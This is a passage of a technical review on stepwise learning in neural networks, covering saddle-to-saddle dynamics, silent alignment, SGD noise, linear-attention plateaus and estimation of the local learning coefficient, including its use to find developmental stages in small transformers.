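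The early layers can have rank greater than one. In an example with eight points on a circle and alternating labels, the best rank-one direction has an escape speed of 0.414, but a direction with a rank-two first layer reaches 0.5. Gradient descent finds this rank-two direction more often in wider networks. So even the first step away from the origin can add more than one feature.

The theorem covers only this first escape. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that wide networks find the fastest direction, that the low-rank layers stay low-rank until the next saddle, and that the function's complexity then grows one rank at a time. A function's rank here is the width of the narrowest intermediate representation it could pass through. Finding the fastest direction is NP-hard even in networks with one hidden layer, so in the worst case the first conjecture might require exponentially many neurons.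 Their experiment with a six-layer network on handwritten digits fits the conjectures. After the first plateau, one singular value dominated in every layer, and a second emerged towards the end of training.

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study later saddles, where some neurons are active and the rest have incoming and outgoing weights of zero. Their networks are homogeneous, meaning that scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. They prove that training that starts close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the inactive neurons' weights stay small but converge in direction. This assumes that the network has reached the saddle. In their experiments, gradient descent then moved to another such saddle with more active neurons, but they do not prove that this must happen. They describe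 saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

The most recent result concerns the length of the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, consider smooth activation functions, squared loss and a single output. The first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the others at ordinary scale. The length of the plateau is then proportional to

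$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\; (r = 1), \qquad \frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma} \;\; (r = 2), \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}} \;\; (r \ge 3)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the size of the correlation between the inputs and the right answers. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten makes the plateau about ten times as long with three small layers and a hundred times as long with four. The total number of layers affects only the constants. The logarithm for two small layers and the power law for more are the same as in linear networks.

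$\Gamma$ has to be positive, so the theory excludes targets with no such correlation. An example is the product of two independent inputs that average zero, which correlates with neither input alone. The benefit of searching may well be another such target, because it probably depends on combinations of features. Rawal and DeWeese also find that when the target contains several nonlinear features, they all grow together during the first escape in a network with one output, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. A single drop in the loss can therefore cover several features, which is a problem for premise 3 as well as premise 1.

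These theorems apply to fully connected networks that start from small weights. Rawal and DeWeese cite reports of stepwise loss curves in more practical architectures, namely image-recognition networks, including vision transformers, as researchers varied the scale of the initial weights or a related setting. These experiments are evidence that the phenomenon extends beyond the proofs, and they confirm that it depends on scale. Any argument about whether a run should have had steps should therefore take its initial weights into account.

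### Changes during a plateau, and steps that merge

The mode equation assumed that the network's weights already lined up with the modes. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, show how random weights come to line up with them. In their setup, the inputs are uncorrelated, one layer starts at zero, and the other starts at a small scale $\rho$ in random directions. Training has two phases. In the first, the directions of the network's modes turn towards those of the target, while the network's output stays near zero and the loss stays at its initial value. In the second, which begins after a time that grows with $\ln(1/\rho)$, the modes' strengths rise and the loss falls.

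The loss curve stays flat during the first phase, even though training is determining which features the network will learn. Comparing the directions of the weights across checkpoints would reveal this process, so a flat loss curve is a poor reason to save fewer checkpoints.

Martin and colleagues also find that the steps can disappear. They let the number of modes grow without limit, with strengths spread over a continuous range. At time $t$ the network has then learned the modes stronger than about

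$$\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{2t}$$

which is essentially the halfway formula solved for $s$. As $t$ increases, this threshold moves smoothly down through the range, and the loss declines without plateaus. The equations are the same ones that produce clear steps when there are only a few well-separated modes. A language model presumably learns a very large number of things of similar usefulness, so this version may describe its total loss better. As with the eight skills in the earlier calculation, each mode still has its own rise.

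### What SGD noise reveals and why the steps survive it

Gradient noise offers another way to follow progress that the loss may hide. Because SGD uses random batches, each update contains a random error. Corlouer and colleagues worked out how large this error is along each mode of a deep linear network, again assuming balanced and aligned weights. If the training answers contain no errors, the diffusion along a mode (the rate at which noise spreads its learned strength) is

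$$D(u) = 2\beta L^2 (s - u)^2\, u^{4(L-1)/L}$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate divided by the batch size. Diffusion is almost zero while the mode waits, increases as the mode grows, and returns to zero when the network has learned it. The peak comes when $u$ is exactly half of $s$ in a two-layer network and 60% of $s$ in a four-layer one. It never comes later than two thirds of the way, however many layers there are.

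Corlouer and colleagues conclude that the peak predicts when the network will have fully learned a feature. Comparing the formula with the mode equation gives a more modest reading, since

$$D = 2\beta \left(\frac{du}{dt}\right)^2$$

when $du/dt$ is the speed due to the gradient alone. The diffusion is a measure of how fast the mode is growing, and its peak comes at the steepest point of the rise. It tells an observer that the network is learning a feature at that moment. It gives no warning during the plateau, when a warning would be most useful.

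Measuring it also requires knowing the mode. In these experiments the researchers chose the target matrix, so they knew its modes, but nobody has identified a corresponding direction for search in a language model. Errors in the training answers also add noise that remains after the network has learned the mode. In a two-layer network, the peak disappears if this label noise exceeds half the strength of the mode, so weak modes become undetectable first.

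Noise of constant size in every weight could push the weights off a saddle and remove the plateau, but SGD noise along a mode shrinks together with the mode. In a two-layer network with a mode of strength 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 32, the noise early in the plateau changes $u$ by about 5% of its current value per unit of time, while the gradient multiplies $u$ by about 7.4. The noise therefore changes the length of the plateau slightly but does not remove it. This comparison is only a heuristic, since the noise also adds a small systematic drift to the full equation.

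Corlouer and colleagues found experimentally, rather than proved, that the steps survive the noise in SGD. In a six-layer linear network with five modes, SGD learned the modes in separate steps and in the same order as noiseless gradient descent, but more slowly. In a comparison with a simulation of their continuous-time equation, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while the simulation took about 30. The theory therefore predicts the order of events more reliably than their timing, which makes it a poor basis for calculating which checkpoints to keep.

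### One task, one loss drop or several

The number of steps also depends on how the network's weights are parameterized, and the clearest case involves attention. An attention head compares a query, computed at one position in the input, with keys computed at the others, and the resulting match scores determine how much information it takes from each. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version without the softmax, which normally turns the match scores into proportions.

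Each training example in their task is a list of pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ followed by a new input $x_q$. The answers follow a linear rule, $y_n = w \cdot x_n$, but $w$ is different in every list, so the network has to infer the rule from the pairs. Let $c$ be the average of $y_n x_n$ over the list. Zhang and colleagues compared two forms of attention:

$$\hat{y}_q = \sum_i v_i\, c^\top U_i\, x_q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{y}_q = \sum_i v_i\, (c^\top k_i)(q_i^\top x_q)$$

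In the first, each head $i$ has a value weight $v_i$ and a single matrix $U_i$ that merges the key and query. Theorists often use this form because it is simpler. In the second, each head has a separate key vector $k_i$ and query vector $q_i$, which is closer to real transformers. With enough heads, the two can represent the same functions.

The merged form is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one output. It has a set of perfect solutions and only one saddle, at zero, so the loss has one plateau and one abrupt drop. The separate form is a sum of products of three factors. If the inputs have $D$ dimensions, it has $2^D$ fixed points, one for each subset of the main directions in which the inputs vary. Training from small weights visits $D + 1$ of them, adding one direction at a time from the most variable to the least. During each drop in the loss, one head's weights grow and align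 with the next direction.

The main experiment used four dimensions with variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and 31 pairs in each list. By the formula, the loss should pause at 1.00, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 before ending at 0.14, and the simulations matched these levels. The time needed to learn a direction increases with the inverse square of its variance, so from the same small start the last direction takes about sixteen times as long as the first. A network stopped on the third plateau would perform regression using only the two directions with the highest variance.

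Trained on the same task, both forms end up computing the same function, but one learned it in a single drop and the other in four. The number of drops therefore does not show how many parts the finished computation has.

Designs between the merged and separate forms produce an intermediate number of plateaus. If each head has $R$ pairs of key and query vectors that share one value weight, the first pair learns slowly until the value weight has grown, and the other pairs then follow quickly. With eight dimensions, Zhang and colleagues found eight clear plateaus for $R = 1$, four for $R = 2$ and two for $R = 4$. They also compared the merged and separate forms with the softmax restored, and again saw one drop in the loss for the merged form and several for the separate one. These experiments all used a single attention layer on an artificial task.

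As in the two-layer linear case, larger initial weights shortened every plateau, and at the largest scale the loss decayed from the start. Zhang and colleagues note that practical initial weights often fall between the two extremes and produce a mixture of both shapes, as in the loss curve when induction heads form in language models.

The choice of optimizer can also affect whether a network learns in steps. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all of its directions have roughly equal size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies an idealized version of Muon, called spectral gradient flow, to the same linear-attention model with separate keys and queries. It finds that all the heads learn at the same time instead of one after another. If this carries over to full-sized networks, search that forms in its own step under Adam might not do so under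 Muon.

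## Measuring model complexity with the local learning coefficient

Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains steps in learning by the path gradient descent takes, while singular learning theory explains them by a competition between solutions based on both their loss and their complexity. Singular learning theory measures complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC). Researchers can estimate the LLC at every saved checkpoint, so it might help test premise 2, the claim that a transition to search would have shown up in the record.

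### Why counting weights fails

Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters. This works when every setting of the parameters gives a different function, but in neural networks many settings give the same function. In the two-layer linear network, every point on the curve $ab = 4$, such as $a = 1, b = 4$ or $a = 2, b = 2$, gives a mode the strength 4. The network has two weights for that mode, but the data determine only their product. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged, and if a neuron never activates, its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the output.

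A trained network can be far less complex than its number of weights would allow. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 1.86 million weights. If the data had determined every weight, the network's local learning coefficient would have been half that number, about 930,000. Their estimates were on the order of 1,000.

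### Complexity as shrinking volume

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss $L$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. The learning coefficient describes how fast this volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ does. With one weight and the loss $w^2$, the volume is the length of the interval $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$, which is $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. With the loss $w^4$, the length is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. Dividing $\epsilon$ by 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter and the second only 10 times shorter. The exponents, 1/2 and 1/4, are the learning coefficients. A weight with no effect on the loss has a coefficient of 0, because its interval doesn't shrink.

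Watanabe proved that under fairly general conditions the volume follows a law of the form

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \epsilon)^{m-1}$$

as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, usually a minor correction. "Local" means that the volume includes only weights near $w^*$. If the loss rises quadratically in all $d$ directions, $\lambda = d/2$. Free directions lower it, and so do directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola. As Lau and colleagues put it, $\lambda$ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when one halves an already small tolerance.

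The coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, whereas rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change measures based on the curvature of the loss.

"Complexity" here is relative to the architecture. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model,

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The identity function has a far shorter description, but its coefficient is 1/2, while that of the lookup table is 1/16. The example is contrived, as they admit, and they think it possible that real networks behave better. Still, a low coefficient does not rule out search, and a rise in the coefficient does not identify what the network has learned.

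### Free energy and Bayesian phase transitions

In Bayesian learning, the posterior probability of a region $R$ of weight space depends on how well the weights in it fit the data and on how many such weights there are. The free energy combines both:

$$F_n(R) = -\ln \int_R e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n$$

$L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, $\varphi$ is the prior (the distribution of belief before seeing data), and $w^*$ is the best point in the region. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability.

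The logarithmic term comes from the volume law. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much less than $1/n$ contribute fully to the integral, and those whose loss exceeds it by much more contribute almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly proportional to $V(1/n)$, or $n^{-\lambda}$, and its negative logarithm contributes $\lambda \ln n$.

Suppose that a network can solve a task in two ways. Solution B has a loss that is lower by 0.01 but a coefficient that is higher by 5. Then

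$$F_n(A) - F_n(B) \approx 0.01\,n - 5 \ln n$$

and B becomes the more probable solution when this difference turns positive, which happens near $n = 4{,}170$.

| Examples $n$ | $0.01\,n$ | $5 \ln n$ | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | about 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 3,000 | 30 | 40.0 | about 23,000 to 1 for A |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | about 4 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | about even |
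| 4,500 | 45 | 42.1 | about 19 to 1 for B |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | about 1,700 to 1 for B |

In this Bayesian phase transition, almost all of the posterior moves from one solution to the other near 4,170 examples, although neither solution changes. The advantage in loss grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty for complexity grows only as $\log n$, so with enough data the better-fitting solution has most of the posterior, however complex it is. If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower coefficient has the higher posterior probability, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. With equal losses and a million examples, a difference of 1 in the coefficient gives odds of a million to one.

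The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\ln n$, and these can move the transition. If A had a further constant advantage of 5, for instance because the prior favoured its region, B would take over near $n = 4{,}730$. The calculation also compares posteriors at different dataset sizes, so it may not predict anything about successive steps of SGD.

### The estimator

Measuring a volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions is not practical. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights near the checkpoint and measure how much worse they are on average. Their estimator is

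$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\Big], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\ln n}$$

where the expectation is over weights drawn from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Big)$$

The first term in the exponent favours weights with low loss. The second pulls the draws towards the checkpoint with strength $\gamma$. Without this term, the draws could come from anywhere in weight space.

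The one-weight examples provide a check on the estimate. With the loss $w^2$ and a negligible pull, the draws follow a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta)$. The average loss equals this variance, so multiplying it by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the average loss is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the estimate is 1/4.

The factor $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. At $\beta = 1$ the draws would come from the ordinary posterior, and smaller values let them spread out more. Watanabe showed in 2013 that at $\beta = 1/\ln n$ the average of $nL_n(w)$ matches the two leading terms of the free energy, so subtracting $nL_n(w^*)$ and dividing by $\ln n$ leaves $\lambda$. His result applies to draws confined to a bounded neighbourhood, and Lau and colleagues conjecture that the soft pull gives the same answer for suitable $\gamma$.

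To generate the draws they use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[-n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big] + \xi, \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \epsilon I)$$

where $B$ is a random batch and $\epsilon$ now stands for the step size. A sequence of such steps is called a chain. In practice, someone measuring a checkpoint would:

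1. Fix a dataset of $n$ examples and compute the loss of the checkpoint on it.
2. Start a chain at the checkpoint and run it until the loss stops rising.
3. Discard everything up to that point (the burn-in), and average the loss over the remaining steps.
4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by $n/\ln n$.
5. Repeat with further chains, and compare the results before averaging them.

With a million examples, the multiplier in the fourth step is 72,382, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an estimate of 724. The multiplier also enlarges errors. If the loss on single examples has a standard deviation of 3, an average over 5,000 batches of 500 has a sampling error of about 0.002, which becomes nearly 140 in the estimate. If a new mechanism raised the coefficient by 50, the researcher could not detect the rise without averaging over many more examples.

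### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues used quite different settings for different networks.

| Network | Step size | Pull $\gamma$ | Steps or draws per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, about 1,000 weights | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 10,000 |
| Linear, about 100 million weights | $2 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1 | 50,000 |
| ResNet18, an image classifier | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 | 2,500 to 3,000 |
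| Digit classifier, 1.86 million weights | $10^{-5}$ | 100 | 400 |
| Two-layer transformer, 3.4 million weights | $10^{-3}$ | 100 | 200 |

They found the step size to matter most. If it is too small, the chain doesn't get far enough from the checkpoint in the time available, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain blow up. As a diagnostic they compute the probability with which an exact sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, would have accepted each step, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower value indicates numerical error and calls for a smaller step. (One sentence in their appendix recommends the reverse, which contradicts the explanation around it.)

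For the pull, they suggest values of $\gamma$ from 1 to 10 when chains misbehave. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) states the aim as covering the whole volume of the minimum without including its neighbours. A simple calculation shows what is at stake. A direction in which the loss rises as $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu u^2$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

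to the estimate. The contribution is close to 1/2 if the curvature $\mu$ is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ and close to zero if it is well below. With a million examples, that threshold is about 0.000014 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.0014 for $\gamma = 100$. The estimator in effect counts the directions steeper than a threshold that the researcher has chosen.

This matters because some directions are neither steep nor completely flat. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) computed the curvatures for all 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and found no gap between steep and flat directions. In the upper part of the range they examined, lowering the threshold by a factor of 100 raised the number of directions above it roughly fifteenfold. An estimate for such a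 model therefore means little without its settings, and two checkpoints are comparable only if the settings were the same.

A chain is long enough when its loss has leveled off. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow upward slope can mean the coefficient is seriously underestimated. For their linear networks, they discarded the first 90% of each chain. The number of chains depends mostly on the available computation. They ran four per estimate for the digit classifier, using the spread between them to judge stability, and 20 for the transformer.

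This sampling can take more compute than the training run itself. In one set of ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with batches of 512 and estimated the coefficient every 1,000 steps, each time using a chain of 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048. Measurement therefore used about 12 times as many examples as training, which is a reason to measure only some of the saved checkpoints.

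### Comparison with known values

For most networks, nobody knows the true coefficient, so estimates can't be checked against it. Deep linear networks are an exception, because the mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for them in 2024. The formula gives the values below for a two-layer linear network of width 10, which has 200 weights. They apply at the most degenerate solutions, where the weights can vary most freely without raising the loss.

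| Rank of the target matrix | Learning coefficient | Half the number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 100 |
| 5 | 47 | 100 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 |

At full rank the coefficient is 50, the same as for a single 10-by-10 matrix, so the second layer's 100 additional weights do not increase it.

Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with Aoyagi's formula in linear networks of up to 100 million weights and found close agreement, including at solutions that SGD had reached. But they evaluated the estimator at randomly generated solutions, and the formula gives only the lowest coefficient that any solution has. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this weakness by constructing solutions whose exact coefficient they could calculate. "Special" solutions were the most degenerate possible, while "generic" ones were arbitrary and on average less degenerate. Calculating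 the coefficient of a generic solution becomes infeasible in large networks, so those tests stopped at about 10,000 weights. Tests at special solutions went up to 100 million.

They compared plain SGLD with four other samplers. One of these, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients, and an Adam-like sampler does something similar. In the larger networks, these two were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than the rest. Plain SGLD was right on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs at those step sizes diverged.

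For a training record, the order of the estimates matters more than their exact values. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often a sampler ranked two solutions correctly, and again the two adaptive samplers did better across step sizes. However, the proportional error varied between solutions, which can distort comparisons between checkpoints. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic solutions and too low at special ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated at generic solutions, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain. If a network moved towards a more degenerate solution during training, plain SGLD would exaggerate the fall in the network's coefficient.

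The benchmark also leaves out some forms of degeneracy. In a deep linear network, the coefficient is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In other networks it can be lower, as it is for the loss $w^4$, so accuracy in linear networks may not carry over, and no theorem guarantees that it does. Existing proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient does not grow too fast far from the minimum, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. They describe the samplers' success as an open theoretical problem.

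### How the estimate fails

A negative estimate is the clearest sign of failure, since the true coefficient at a minimum cannot be negative. It means the chain found weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. An extreme case is the saddle at $a = b = 0$ in the two-layer mode of strength 1, where the loss is 0.5. With a million examples and $\gamma = 1$, a chain that leaves this saddle soon reaches losses near zero, and the estimate is about −36,000 for a model with two weights. The estimator is therefore least trustworthy on the plateaus where, according to the theory of saddles, a network's next step develops.

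Checkpoints from the middle of a run are rarely at a minimum, and a positive estimate doesn't prove that a checkpoint is at one. The loss may fall along some directions and rise along others, and their contributions to the estimate partly cancel. Lau and colleagues suggest correcting negative estimates with a smaller step size, a shorter chain or a stronger pull toward the checkpoint, but each change makes the chain explore less and can hide the problem without solving it.

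Another remedy, used by Ji and colleagues, is to replace the loss on the data with the divergence between the altered network's predictions and the checkpoint's own. Every checkpoint is then an exact minimum, because its divergence from itself is zero. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same divergence to estimate local volume around networks that are far from any minimum of the loss. Both approaches measure how tightly the network's current behaviour constrains its weights, even if further training would remove some of that behaviour.

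Chains can also drift without producing a negative estimate. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that SGLD chains with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A pull towards the checkpoint strong enough to prevent this made the draws reflect only the prior and not the loss. Because neither setting measures the neighbourhood of the checkpoint, they instead drew weights at set distances from it and kept only the draws that nearly preserved its predictions. When they moved the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, all 256 draws passed for 99.96% of pairs of component and checkpoint. At 20%, all 256 passed for 52% of pairs.

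Some samplers fail more visibly than others. In a small transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD produced undefined values when the step size was too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers. In the linear networks, the Adam-like sampler also got worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning, notes that its SGLD estimates are probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size.

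Tuning still relies heavily on judgement. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes choosing settings mainly by looking at plots of the loss along the chain, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work. Researchers who want to use the coefficient as evidence should at least re-estimate it at every checkpoint with several step sizes and pull strengths. A rise or a flat curve that appears at only one setting is weak evidence about whether the network changed.

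### The largest models measured

According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied the coefficient and closely related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. The larger case appears to be *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which used SGLD to sample weights around a version of Gemma 2 9B. It estimated susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to changes in the data, rather than the coefficient itself. That leaves 6.9 billion parameters as the largest size reported for the coefficient, about 70 times the size of the largest networks in which anyone has compared an estimate with a known value. Those networks were linear.

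## Stages found in transformers with the local learning coefficient

Researchers have estimated the LLC in models with billions of parameters, but most of the evidence about what a change in it means comes from much smaller ones. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate while they trained two small transformers. They divided each run into stages where the estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in structure and behaviour that coincided with the stages. (The version published in 2025 has "and" instead of "Drives" in its title, which fits the evidence better.)

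The first model has about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, without the feed-forward layers of a standard transformer. It predicts the next token in text from the Pile, a large public dataset. The second has about 50,000 parameters and infers a linear rule from examples in its context. This task, in-context linear regression, is the one Zhang and colleagues used.

### Reading boundaries from the curve

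To find the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or fell below a small tolerance. Based on Bayesian phase transitions, they expected a network's complexity to level off if it settles briefly near one solution before moving to the next. The boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the use of a logarithmic axis, but once these are fixed, the procedure requires no further judgement.

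*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, gives the changes in loss and LLC for each stage of the language model's training.

| Stage | Steps | Share of training | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Matching development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | 1.8% | −2.33 | +26.4 | Pairs of tokens |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | 11.2% | −1.22 | +22.5 | Positions, common short sequences |
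| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | 4% | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | 17% | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | 66% | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

The boundaries before and after LM3 are turning points in the curve. At the other two boundaries, the curve only flattened between rises, so finding them depends more on the tolerance. The turning points come from a fall of 1.57 during LM3, after a rise of about 49, and a fall that small could easily be estimation error in a single run. But Hoogland and colleagues trained five models with different seeds and found LM1 to LM4 in all of them. LM5 split into further stages in three of the five, though by then the estimates were too noisy to support any conclusion.

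### What happened in each stage

During LM1, the model learned bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another. Its predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies at the end of the stage, when the cross-entropy between the two was only 0.3 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) above the lowest possible value.

For LM2, Hoogland and colleagues zeroed the positional embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text. This barely changed the loss before step 900 but increased it afterwards. The model also became much better at predicting the last token of common three- and four-token sequences.

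A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds information to each position about the token just before it, and an induction head uses that information to find what followed the current token the last time that token appeared. Over LM3 and LM4, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the preceding token. In LM4, two heads in the second layer began to match the current text with its earlier occurrence, and the model became better at using distant context.

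During LM2, the heads that would form the induction circuit began to read from and write to shared dimensions, before attention patterns or outputs measurably changed. Even excluding this preparation, the circuit took from step 6,500 to step 17,000 to form, which is 21% of training. Induction heads, often cited as the standard example of a sudden transition, fit premise 1 only loosely in this run.

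By the end of stage LR1, the regression model predicted zero regardless of the examples, which is the best prediction that doesn't use them. In LR2 it learned to use the examples. During LR3 and LR4 it got worse on inputs much larger than those in training, while many weights in its normalization layers, which rescale the activations, shrank towards zero. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LR5. The same five stages appeared with all five random seeds.

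The two runs have eight boundaries in total, and only LR1–LR2 and LR2–LR3 are clearly visible in the loss. Two standard measures of the loss's curvature also missed three of the four boundaries in the regression model. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues also analyzed how the model's outputs changed over training, a method that does not rely on the LLC. In the language model, this analysis picked out steps 7,000 and 17,700, which are close to two of the four boundaries.

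### When complexity fell

The LLC, a measure of a network's complexity, can fall while new structure forms, so anyone monitoring a run only for rises could miss it. This happened in LM3, while the previous-token heads were forming. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible, but leave the question open. The LLC also fell in LR3 and LR4, and they have a more specific idea about why.

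If one layer stops passing one of its independent directions to a layer with 64 outputs, the 64 weights applied to that direction no longer affect anything, so the coefficient falls by 32. The shrinking normalization weights could have had this kind of effect, and so could attention heads that came to attend to fixed positions regardless of content. However, the argument strictly requires the lost direction to vanish completely, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it does not in the real model. In the embedding, for instance, the weakest direction still accounted for 2.9% of the variance, compared with about 24% for each of the others.

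Neither theory of stepwise learning readily explains these falls. In the saddle-to-saddle dynamics of linear networks, complexity only increases. The free energy formula favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss, but an ideal Bayesian posterior would not have concentrated on the more complex one first.

Falls in the LLC need explaining as much as rises do. The LLC describes the whole network, so if a new mechanism adds 5 while a simplification removes 7, the LLC falls by 2. The formation of search might even lower the LLC by itself, if one general procedure replaced many memorized responses.

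### One head or one kind of data at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, made the measure more specific in two ways. The weight-refined LLC keeps all weights fixed except those of one component, such as an attention head. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the training mix. With $v$ for the component's weights, $u^*$ for the fixed remainder and $L'_n$ for the loss on the chosen data, the combined estimate is

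$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_v\,L'_n(u^*, v) - L'_n(u^*, v^*)\Big]$$

where the random draws now move only $v$.

Wang and colleagues applied the weight-refined local learning coefficient to the same kind of two-layer language model. They sorted the attention heads by their behaviour at the end of training into previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and multigram heads, which predict memorized sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. The heads' weight-refined curves looked alike early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues clustered the curves by shape alone, the clusters matched the types assigned from behaviour.

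In the second layer, heads with a higher coefficient had memorized more multigrams, while heads with a lower one carried out simple algorithms such as induction or bracket matching. This somewhat supports the worry that a general procedure could register as low complexity.

Computer code is full of repeated names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues then predicted that induction heads would have a higher coefficient on code than on the training mix. They also predicted that heads that memorize multigrams uncommon in code would have a lower one. Both predictions held. Measuring on code also separated two induction heads whose ordinary weight-refined values were nearly identical at the end of training. To check this difference, they ablated each head (removed its contribution) and looked at the text where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, those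 passages contained more punctuation and other structural patterns.

### How the multigram circuit was found

A single attention head can predict simple multigrams, but more complex ones may require heads in both layers to cooperate. Wang and colleagues expected this cooperation to begin around LM3, when the two-layer model starts to behave differently from a one-layer model. They looked for it in four steps:

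1. They had a trained one-layer model generate the data for a data-refined LLC. The result measures how much each head encodes about patterns simple enough for one layer.
2. Around LM3, this measure began to fall relative to the ordinary one. The relative fall was especially large in the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because ablation showed that those heads mainly predicted multigrams throughout training.
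3. They examined one first-layer head at two checkpoints. At step 8,500, ablating it hurt one set of multigrams. By the end of training, ablating it hurt bracket matching, which a particular second-layer head also performs.
4. On artificial sentences with brackets, they ablated the first-layer multigram heads but changed only the signal reaching that second-layer head. With nested brackets, this began to increase the loss at about the time they had predicted. Without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training.

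A separate measure of how strongly heads in one layer read from heads in the other also rose for these pairs during LM4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first-layer heads gave up some simple multigrams and began to support the second layer, which specialized in more complex ones.

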